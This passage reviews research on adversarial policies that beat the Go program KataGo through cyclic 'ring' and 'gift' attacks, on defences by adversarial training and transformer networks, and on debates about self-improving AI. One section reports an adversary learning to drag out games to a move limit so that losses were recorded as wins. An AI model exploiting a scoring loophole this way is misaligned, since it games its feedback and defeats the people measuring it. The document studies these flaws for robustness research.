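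But this attack reveals little about how well KataGo judges a fight, and a small amount of search mostly stops it. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits and to zero by 32 visits. Without search, KataGo was also easy to provoke into passing too early. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves and passed when that would win.

The team then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids the program from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is certainly its own. The adversary lost every game against the patched program. The patch caused a small problem in seki, where passing can be the right move but KataGo now sometimes has to give up its stones instead. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network's weights, learned to set up that situation.

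### A cyclic attack from start to finish

Wang and colleagues next trained a new adversary, again from random weights, against the patched KataGo. It found a way to win that doesn't depend on passing. They describe one typical game, with the adversary as White and KataGo as Black, using 1,600 visits per move:

1. White opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
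2. At move 20, White starts to build a small, square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere, White mostly stays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black.
3. Black's stones around the small group join into a ring, a single group that loops round and connects to itself.
4. From move 74, White slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, which takes more than 100 moves.
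5. At move 189, Black can still save the ring with a simple move that a person who has played for only a few months might find. KataGo plays somewhere else, and from then on nothing can save it.
6. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black has no way to make up the loss.

White's small group in the middle was dead only because the ring of stones around it seemed safe. Capturing the ring therefore also rescues the group.

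In most of these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for nearly the whole game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, long after the last chance to prevent it. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

The adversary developed this strategy gradually. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating a KataGo that played without search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, surrounded by ko fights and stray stones. By 270 million steps, it mostly used rings. Until nearly 500 million steps, it still struggled against a KataGo that used search. It then began to build traps that took more moves to complete.

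As the adversary improved against the latest network, it got worse against one of the early, weak ones. The weak network seems to survive because it makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happen to save the ring.

### How often it works, and at what cost

The final adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
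|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman with more than 128 visits. At 4,096 visits, the result implies an exploitability of about 0.95 or more, out of a maximum of 1.

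The figure for 10 million visits is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 83%. Even 58% would be remarkable against an opponent that would need over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary had also never trained against that much search.

The adversary wins or loses by large margins. The project's web page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, mostly by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it has little left if the trap fails. The trap also needs space, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

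More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits, and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion visits. This selected for hard positions, since they all came from games KataGo had lost.

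The adversary also adapted to deeper search. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 when KataGo searched much less. The adversary itself played no better with more than 600 visits.

Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Much of that computation went to KataGo's own deep searches late in the curriculum. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. These percentages are small because KataGo's training was so large. Finding the flaw still took over four times as much computation as Wu's whole 2019 run.

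### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs that other teams had trained separately. The adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, so it often predicted the wrong moves.

These win rates are low, and with so few games the true rate against ELF OpenGo could be from about 1% to 8%. But top professionals almost never beat such programs, and this adversary plays ordinary Go very badly. It probably won so rarely because it had trained specifically to lure KataGo into building rings.

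A human could adjust the plan to each opponent. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to the team's page *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot on the KGS server at the time. In his one loss, he captured the ring but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

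Pelrine even beat the KGS bot after giving it nine handicap stones. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, received two stones in his match against KataGo. A professional given nine stones would beat any opponent almost every time, so general skill at Go can't explain Pelrine's result.

### The triangle

The cyclic adversary is a weak player against humans. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points both times. The team let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

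Three kinds of player therefore beat each other in a circle:

- The adversary beats KataGo, in 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits.
- KataGo beats human professionals.
- Human amateurs beat the adversary.

Professionals beat amateurs, so the cycle runs through almost the whole range of skill. No single Elo rating can describe the adversary. Its score against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put it about 620 points above a program that is stronger than every human, while its games on KGS put it among the beginners. This also seriously challenges the claim that cycles become rare at high levels of play.

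The evidence for each side of the triangle differs. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength through ELF OpenGo, whose prototype had beaten professionals 20–0, rather than by having KataGo play professionals. They gave it an Elo rating of about 4,500 with 512 visits, when the best human had 3,845. This estimate assumes that results carry over from one opponent to the next, which the triangle contradicts. Still, professionals accept that they can't beat such programs in an even game of ordinary Go.

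The adversary's games against amateurs are an imperfect test of its strength, because its search treated each human as KataGo without search and so predicted their moves badly. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

The adversary learned its strange style of play by training to win, under rules that KataGo had also trained on and with an adapted version of KataGo's training program. It had a smaller network and a modified search, but the change of opponent determined what it learned. Against a frozen KataGo, building a dead group was a good strategy because it led to a win, even though the same strategy would lose to almost anyone else.

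### What "superhuman" means

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post about the attack, argued that a program isn't superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat it. Its author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors had learned reliable versions of the basic ideas of Go, such as liberties and live groups.

Commenters objected that Pelrine had used a strategy that a machine had found with a large amount of computation. The author replied that a chess player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a flaw in one of his openings and uses it to win has still beaten Carlsen. One commenter responded that it would be less clear who had won if the player had first practised millions of times against a perfect simulation of Carlsen.

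The author answered that nobody can memorise every line of play, so a human has to learn a general idea and apply it to new positions, as any student of the game does. The author also doubted that a weak player could beat Carlsen with any such idea. Pelrine had to recognise when a ring was ready to capture and keep enough territory elsewhere, so he was doing more than repeating moves. But he was a strong amateur, so his wins don't show that a beginner could do the same.

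Some of the argument was about the post's original description of Go as "unsolved". Commenters pointed out that a game is solved only when somebody has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go on the full board. Another commenter thought that only KataGo might have the flaw, but withdrew this after a member of Wang's team described the results against other programs. The team member added that winning 3.5% of games against the world's top human would correspond to a rating in the top 250.

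Much of the remaining disagreement is about two different measures of strength. With $u(\pi,\sigma)$ again standing for the average result of $\pi$ against $\sigma$, let $D$ be a population of opponents, such as professionals and other Go programs. Then

$$\text{average strength} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}\big[u(\pi,\sigma)\big], \qquad \text{worst-case strength} = \min_{\sigma}\,u(\pi,\sigma).$$

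Ratings and ordinary matches measure average performance. KataGo is superhuman by that standard, and the attack barely changes its average. In a comment on the post, Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, its overall win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before them.

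In the worst case, KataGo loses nearly every game to an opponent that a novice can beat. Worst-case strength alone is a poor definition of skill because, as Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that always loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

There is also no human figure to compare it with, because nobody can play a million training games against an unchanging professional to measure their worst-case strength. A person who had lost a large group this way would probably notice the pattern after a game or two, while the bot on KGS kept losing to it because its network didn't change between games.

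Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training it takes to learn to beat a player. Learning to beat KataGo when it played without search took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo had the passing patch and used 4,096 visits, its opponent needed 4.7% to win about 65% of games and 7.6% to win 94%.

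## Attempts to defend Go programs against such attacks

Whether a defence works is also evidence about what caused the flaw. If KataGo lost its rings because it had rarely seen one in danger, training on such positions should fix the problem. If its network design was the cause, a different design should help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested both ideas in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Four of the five researchers had worked on the original attack, and they used the same method to attack each defended program.

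### What counts as a good defence

A program can beat every known adversary and still lose to the next one. Tseng and colleagues therefore proposed three standards.

One test of robustness compares the program with people. The program fails if an observer who can see exactly where it is about to go wrong could reliably turn a loss into a win by letting an ordinary human player choose the move there.

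Another is the cost of an attack, much as Timbers and colleagues had suggested. If $C(\sigma)$ is the computation needed to train an adversary $\sigma$, the robustness of program $\pi$ at level $p$ is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_\sigma\big\{\,C(\sigma) : \sigma \text{ wins at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games against } \pi\,\big\},$$

where $\sigma$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$. Nobody can try every possible adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on $R_p$. A copy of the program wins half its games against the original, so $R_{0.5}$ can't exceed the cost of training the program itself.

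The last standard is how much extra search helps. A program that searches more soon beats a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If an adversary's win rate falls more slowly than the copy's, extra search does not correct the mistakes that the adversary exploits very well.

The researchers measured training compute in GPU-days, meaning days on one V100 graphics card. They estimated that the KataGo network targeted in the original attack had taken 21,681 GPU-days to train, more than Wang and colleagues' minimum of 15,881. On this estimate, training the original attack took 10% as much compute as training KataGo, instead of 14%.

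### Training on known attacks

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo played both sides, so it could learn from the results to recognize when a ring was in danger. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring positions.

KataGo learned slowly from so few games. The original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but the adversary eventually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

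Tseng and colleagues repeated this against two later networks. The table shows how often the best cyclic adversary trained against each network won, and how much new training it needed:

| KataGo network | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | New training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 97% | – | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | 47% | – | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 1,098 |
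| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 293 |

The later attacks needed less new training because each started from an earlier adversary. Including its predecessors, the last adversary took 3,671 GPU-days to train, or 9% of the compute used to train the network it beat.

The rising win rates don't show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. The adversary that attacked the December network was trained on a long curriculum of KataGo versions and settled on one narrow pattern, making nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's retraining had left fewer patterns that still worked. In February 2024, KataGo's developer, David Wu, added positions from this attack to the training data. By May, the same adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

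The attack on the May 2024 network used a larger, longer ring. The researchers stopped training that adversary while it was still improving, because games against a deeply searching KataGo had come to require a lot of compute.

A person could use the new attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the original attack, studied the adversaries' games and then played without computer help against the December 2023 network. According to the team's web page *Positional adversarial training*, he needed more than 20 attempts to copy the narrow attack at 512 visits. He succeeded only after adding a distracting move that threatened to capture other stones while taking a liberty from the ring. The larger ring worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

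### A different flaw: the gift attack

To find other weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to use rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. The team estimates that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

In this attack, KataGo plays a move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position. The adversary sets this up beside one of its dead groups, and the captured space gives the group its second eye.

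In one sample game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. Its first gift, at move 206, was still harmless. At move 344, another gift revived a dead group, and a second group came back the same way soon afterwards. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without superko. Wu later found that older KataGo networks also misjudged such positions, so the defence against cyclic attacks probably didn't cause this flaw.

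Search works much better against the gift attack than against the cyclic attack. The gift attack becomes far less effective above about 1,000 visits, because the damage comes within a few moves of the gift and KataGo doesn't have to look as far ahead. Pelrine managed the gift attack against KataGo without search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

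While training the gift adversary, the researchers also found a loophole in their win condition. Training games stopped at a move limit, and the stones then on the board decided the winner. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the limit, which could turn a losing position into a recorded win. When the researchers counted all such games as losses, the share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they penalized these games more than the worst ordinary loss.

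### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's retraining used few attack positions and covered only attacks that people had already found. Tseng and colleagues next tried to work through the possible attacks systematically. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest in self-play, until its results against the adversary level off.
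2. Train the adversary further against the new KataGo, now frozen, until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its computing budget.

The 18% was more than 200 times the share of ring games that KataGo's own defence started with. The self-play games were meant to preserve its ordinary skill.

KataGo defended well against attacks it had trained on. With 256 visits, each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably helped by the games from all earlier rounds that remained in its training data.

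The ninth adversary, trained against the final KataGo, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all earlier rounds and the original attack, took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of the final KataGo's total. Most of the adversary's compute is counted in both totals, because the earlier adversaries were also used to train KataGo. The ninth round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days.

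All nine adversaries used rings but varied the stones inside them. The second built a very large group there, the seventh and eighth used ko fights, and the ninth used a small diamond of four stones. A human player can defend against all of them by capturing the inside group before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo learned to handle each variation but did not learn this general defense.

The ninth adversary had learned from every earlier round, which an outside attacker couldn't normally do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary against only the final KataGo, again starting from the early version that didn't use rings. This adversary found a new cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo.

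This adversary gets KataGo to build its ring with "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of one line. The joint is normally secure, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the joint's owner can play on the other. In a sample game on the team's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary began threatening to split these joints at move 217. KataGo connected them at moves 218 and 220, and each connection reduced the ring's liberties. KataGo then made a mistake at move 222, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many adversary stones that had only one liberty.

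The adversary used 600 visits per move against KataGo's 512, but that small advantage doesn't explain its success. It still won 13% of its games without any search.

KataGo lost far less often when it searched more deeply. At 4,096 visits, this adversary won 4% of games, and another, which started from the finished cyclic adversary, won 5%. Both had nearly stopped improving when their training ended. More training might still have helped, because the original adversary had also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat deep search. The ninth adversary's results show that the final KataGo could still lose at high visit counts.

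The nine rounds seem to have given broader protection than KataGo's own retraining. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network won only 5% of games against the final KataGo from the nine rounds. The ninth adversary won 36% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network.

The defense made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final version was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original, but still far stronger than any human.

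Finding the attacks also took about 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and KataGo's extra training took 282. Faster ways to find attacks would therefore let a defender train against many more of them, but would also help attackers, who need to find only one that works.

### Changing the network

The Go programs that had lost to cyclic attacks probably all used convolutional networks, which work mostly locally. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that the rule might fail for larger groups.

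A ring of stones could mislead a network that counts liberties by passing a running total from one part of a chain to the next. This method counts each liberty once along a line, but in a ring the total can return to where it started and the network can count the same liberties again, making the chain seem safer than it is. This is a simplified explanation, and nobody has shown that KataGo's network works this way.

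Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the vulnerability by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and every layer can combine information from any of them, however far apart. They trained it from random weights on games it played against itself, so it couldn't inherit the vulnerability from a convolutional program.

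The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network but reached about the level of the best humans when it searched deeply. It ranked as high as ninth on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

The vision transformer was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Without any new training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer had taken 563 GPU-days to train. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack, which he found easier than his other attacks on the defended programs. His game is on the team's *Vision transformer* page.

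The researchers also built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they changed one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White only 1.7%. So the ring caused the error, even though the whole position is easier to evaluate on such a small board. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly too.

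As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with similar settings. The adversary that had trained against the transformer also beat this network, so its attack didn't depend on a weakness specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger, but the transformer reached a higher level of play before this happened. It might therefore be slightly more robust than a convolutional network of equal strength.

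### A hybrid network, and KataGo's move to transformers

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues developed ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. For the full-size board, they trained two ten-block networks on a million games by strong human players, one with only convolutional blocks and the other with three transformer blocks.

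| | Convolution only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against four KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Error in recognising rings (mean squared) | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Estimated chance that the cyclic attack succeeds | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in recognising ladders | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The estimates of the attack's success come from 24 games that Wang and colleagues provided. Both networks learned from the same human games, so the difference is good evidence that a network's design affects how badly it misjudges rings.

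Those games are weaker evidence that ResTNet would resist a determined attacker, because the adversary had trained against KataGo rather than ResTNet. The vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to an adversary trained against KataGo, but 78% once the adversary had trained against it. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid design as more robust but still vulnerable.

KataGo itself switched to transformers in 2026. On 29 July, its developers used the website of its public training run to announce the first release that supports transformers, which they described as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks. On 25 August, they said self-play would soon switch to the first transformer in the run. By 15 September, training was going well, although the developers thought problems in the process were still holding the new networks back. A transformer now has the highest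 reliable rating in the run.

Those announcements don't include any tests against cyclic attacks. The ratings can't substitute for such tests, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which rarely attack each other this way. Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that the switch to transformers removed the flaw. KataGo's transformers differ in design from theirs and have had far more training, so they could be harder to attack. If they are, it won't be clear how much the design contributed, because the training run has also been adding attack positions since 2022.

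### What could explain the flaw

A vision transformer developed the same weakness without using convolution, so convolution is not a necessary cause. It may still make the problem worse, as the ResTNet comparison suggests. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

A broader version of Wu's idea of a local rule is still plausible. A transformer can use information from the whole board at once, but it doesn't have to, and a local rule that works in almost every ordinary game might be easier to learn. The 11 by 11 position fits this explanation because changing one stone corrected the transformer's judgement. That result also suggests that the size of the group isn't the only problem. But all these tests covered only how the programs judged positions and played, and several different internal rules could produce the same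 mistakes.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program playing itself has little reason to explore unusual positions. The transformer's one loss to a professional fits this account, since it misplayed a complicated corner opening called the Flying Dagger, as early versions of KataGo had. KataGo improved only after its developers manually added positions from that opening to its training, and the transformer's training didn't include them. Two different networks had therefore developed the same weakness through similar self-play.

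However, self-play can't be the whole explanation if ResTNet's measurements are right. The convolution-only network in that comparison learned from human games but still misjudged rings badly. Human players also rarely let a large ring get into danger, so the weakness may arise because such positions are rare in both kinds of training data.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the results of the nine rounds either. By the end, KataGo had played a great many games against adversaries that built rings, and a new variation still beat it. Each adversary tended to repeat one pattern, though, so KataGo may have seen only a few kinds of ring. Training against hundreds of different attacks might teach the general idea. Or networks trained this way might keep learning individual patterns, and each added attack would then help only a little.

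Every program in the tests was a deep network, so the results can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. Training a Go network against a population of opponents, or with DeepNash's method, would help show which explanation is right. If cyclic attacks failed against that network, the narrowness of ordinary self-play would be the more likely cause, whereas if they still worked, it would be the way networks generalise. Tseng and colleagues suggest both methods but tested neither. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while an adversary trains against it, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target.

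## What these cases are taken to show about self-improving AI

AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in three days without training on human games. Within days of its publication in October 2017, researchers were arguing about what this meant for AI in general.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on rapid progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson had debated "foom" years earlier, their word for a single AI whose abilities grow so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter more.

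In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program had become stronger. One lab had pulled far ahead with a simple design, and Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to surpassing them all in about two years. Most of Yudkowsky's case for foom had relied on an AI improving itself, but here people had made the improvements and progress was still very fast.

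He conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo isn't a general AI, but noted that humans had needed centuries to learn Go too. He argued that Hanson would now have to assume that the wider world contains vital facts that even a very fast learner couldn't pick up quickly in order to expect slow progress elsewhere.

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could grow relative to everyone else, across tasks as varied as those of the world economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines many tools, and the hard part is managing the combination. Hanson had argued in an earlier post about Go, *How different AGI software*, that big single advances are rare and that most value comes from many small ones. According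 to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big advances are among the things that could change his mind.

Later evidence from Go supports parts of both positions. Two changes to the network's design added about 1,200 Elo points with the same training games, which fits Yudkowsky's view of architecture. But one of them, residual blocks, came from image-recognition research, so DeepMind did rely on a component from elsewhere. DeepMind's lead was also short. Facebook had reproduced the method by 2019, and in the same year Wu trained a stronger program with about a fiftieth of Facebook's computation. But DeepMind had published its method, so this is weak evidence about how long a secretive lab could stay ahead.

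The three days are also a misleading measure of how quickly AlphaGo Zero learned, because it played 4.9 million games in that time. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play as many. Humanity as a whole has surely played more, so Yudkowsky's comparison with centuries of human play is fair. But AlphaGo Zero learned much more slowly per game than a single professional does.

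A commenter on Hanson's reply suggested looking at whether AI systems keep gaining ability over the long run without becoming more complex. This has partly happened in board games. AlphaZero stopped using the board's symmetries, MuZero looked ahead without using the rules, and KLENT removed search from training. KataGo instead added components to save computation. But each of these networks played only one game, and Hanson's question was about breadth of ability.

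Language models are a better test of that. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had been surprised by how simple a design could produce general abilities, and that the outcome was further from Hanson's position than he had himself predicted. However, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson had emphasised and that AlphaGo Zero did without.

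### Christiano on search and imitation

Paul Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, saw the program as an example of a general method, in which search improves on the network's quick guess at a move and training teaches the network to make the better choice directly. Christiano, who works on making AI systems safe, calls the improving step "amplification". If $A_k$ is the quick policy after $k$ rounds, the loop is

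$$A_{k+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(A_k),$$

and it settles when amplification no longer changes the policy. Outside Go, $A$ could be a program that answers questions. To amplify it, one would use it several times, first to break a hard question into parts and then to answer each part.

Christiano was interested in the loop because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a reward, and it isn't clear how to write a reward that captures what people want. If an amplification step made a policy more capable while preserving its aims, repeating the step could turn an aligned policy into a powerful one that was still aligned. He hoped that letting the policy "think longer" might work as such a step in the real world, though he didn't think tree search would.

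In a reply on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky objected that a system isn't necessarily aligned just because it is made of aligned parts, meaning parts that pursue what people want. Commenters on Christiano's post also pointed out that in Go the program can play both sides of a simulated game, and the rules determine a winner even if both sides play badly. A long chain of reasoning about an open question doesn't end in a definite result like that.

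KataGo's losses suggest that self-play training can settle on a policy with serious errors, even in a game with exact results. In a few hard positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a search of a billion visits, and a network trained to copy that search would have copied the mistake.

### The assumption of a fixed set of tasks

Some arguments that self-improvement must run out assume that the tasks stay the same. Let $D$ be a fixed distribution of tasks, and let $J_D(\pi)$ be a program's average score on them, between 0 and 1. If the score changes by $g_k$ in round $k$, then after any number of rounds

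$$\sum_k g_k \le 1 - J_D(\pi_0).$$

If the maximum score is 1, a program that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4, however long it trains. If its score never falls, its gains must shrink towards zero. If the score measures how well the program predicts experts' moves, a perfect score shows only that it can imitate them perfectly.

This is correct, but self-play doesn't keep $D$ fixed, because the opponent and the positions change as the program improves.

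The other assumptions still hold:

| Part of AlphaGo Zero | During training |
|---|---|
| Network weights | change at every step |
| Opponent | changes when a new network passes its test |
| Positions and games | change as the players improve |
| Policy targets | change because the search uses a newer network |
| Rules and scoring | stay the same |
| Goal of winning | stays the same |
| Search formula, loss function and network design | stay the same |

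Because the goal of a fixed game doesn't change, neither does the limit on performance. If the players swap sides, no player can average more than 0 against perfect play. In the toy game with a pile of stones, policy iteration stopped improving once it reached perfect play. This argument doesn't establish how high the limit is in a given game, but in Go it is well above human play.

AlphaGo Zero also never changed how it learned. DeepMind's engineers designed the learning procedure and revised it between programs. Progress did build on itself in one way, because a better network improved the search, which then produced better training targets. But the program's rating rose quickly and then flattened, so this feedback was not enough to make progress accelerate, at least with a network of fixed size.

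Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, makes a similar distinction. He describes self-play as a typical case of self-improvement, because the program's actions shape its later experience. In self-modification, the program's actions also change its internal workings. He argues that letting a program change more of itself can only raise its highest possible performance, because it could always go back to the old settings. But the program might not reach that performance, and it might learn to change itself for the worse.

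AI systems have started to work on learning procedures. Claude ran the experiments for Eric Jang's 2026 rebuild of AlphaGo, and could change the code as well as the settings. According to the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, language models were already fairly good at running experiments and tuning settings, but struggled to choose the next question and to get out of dead ends. In Jang's project, Claude changed how the Go program learned, under a person's direction, so the Go program was not redesigning itself.

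### Schaul's conditions, applied to Go

Schaul considers a closed system, one that gets no information from outside. He argues that an agent in such a system can master any ability if it meets three conditions:

- **Feedback:** the signal it learns from contains enough information and agrees with what an outside observer wants.
- **Coverage:** its experience includes everything the observer cares about.
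- **Capacity:** it has enough memory and computing power.

Go meets the feedback condition unusually well because a computer can score every finished game exactly. Small changes can spoil this, as when a move limit let Tseng and colleagues' adversary get lost games recorded as wins. Schaul points out that learning can correct behaviour but not the feedback itself, and Tseng and colleagues had to change the scoring.

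Self-play only partly met the coverage condition. Large rings of stones in danger of capture rarely came up in KataGo's self-play games, its results in those games didn't reveal the gap, and even very deep search didn't fully make up for it. The gains from regret-guided restarts suggest that ordinary self-play leaves out useful positions.

Whether coverage is good enough depends on what the observer wants. KataGo's experience was enough to beat professionals in ordinary games, but not to beat every possible opponent. This makes Schaul's claim hard to use for prediction. After a program fails, one can say that its coverage was too narrow, but nobody knew this about KataGo until an attack worked.

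Schaul is mainly interested in systems that learn through language, and he thinks none of the usual training methods gives them adequate feedback. Predicting the next word can't take a system beyond the text it was trained on. Human ratings reflect what people want but come from outside the system. A learned model of those ratings can run inside the system, but the system may exploit that model's errors.

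Schaul proposes training on many "language games", each with its own rules and score, and adding a judge that decides which games are worth playing. The agent might eventually write its own games, so its objectives would change along with its data. But Schaul acknowledges that there is no well-defined score for choosing among games. Li and colleagues' GameSmith, which writes new games for language models, is a limited version of this idea because fixed code still decides who wins.

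### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They argue that human data can teach a system only what people already know, while an agent that acts and observes the results can discover more and never runs out of data. AlphaGo Zero is the obvious precedent, since within a day of training it overtook a network trained on human games.

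In their history of AI, however, AlphaGo belongs to an earlier "era of simulation". TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* reports that they date the era of experience from 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof earned a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned by working with a formal system that checks proofs automatically. This extends the approach beyond board games but keeps the kind of exact feedback that made it work in Go.

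Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, while some researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic think such models can still go a long way. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation without an established commercial product, and that AlphaZero is the project's main model. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) lists Wojciech Czarnecki, who had worked on the spinning-top theory of games, among the new recruits. The investment reflects confidence in Silver's record and is not evidence that the method works outside games.

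Sutton's own views point to a difficulty with using AlphaZero as a model for self-improving AI. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises his "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. AlphaZero didn't face this problem because its simulator was the game itself. If Sutton is right, an agent can't train in a simulator for millions of attempts and then act reliably in the world, as AlphaZero could in a match.

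### Why AlphaGo's search doesn't carry over simply

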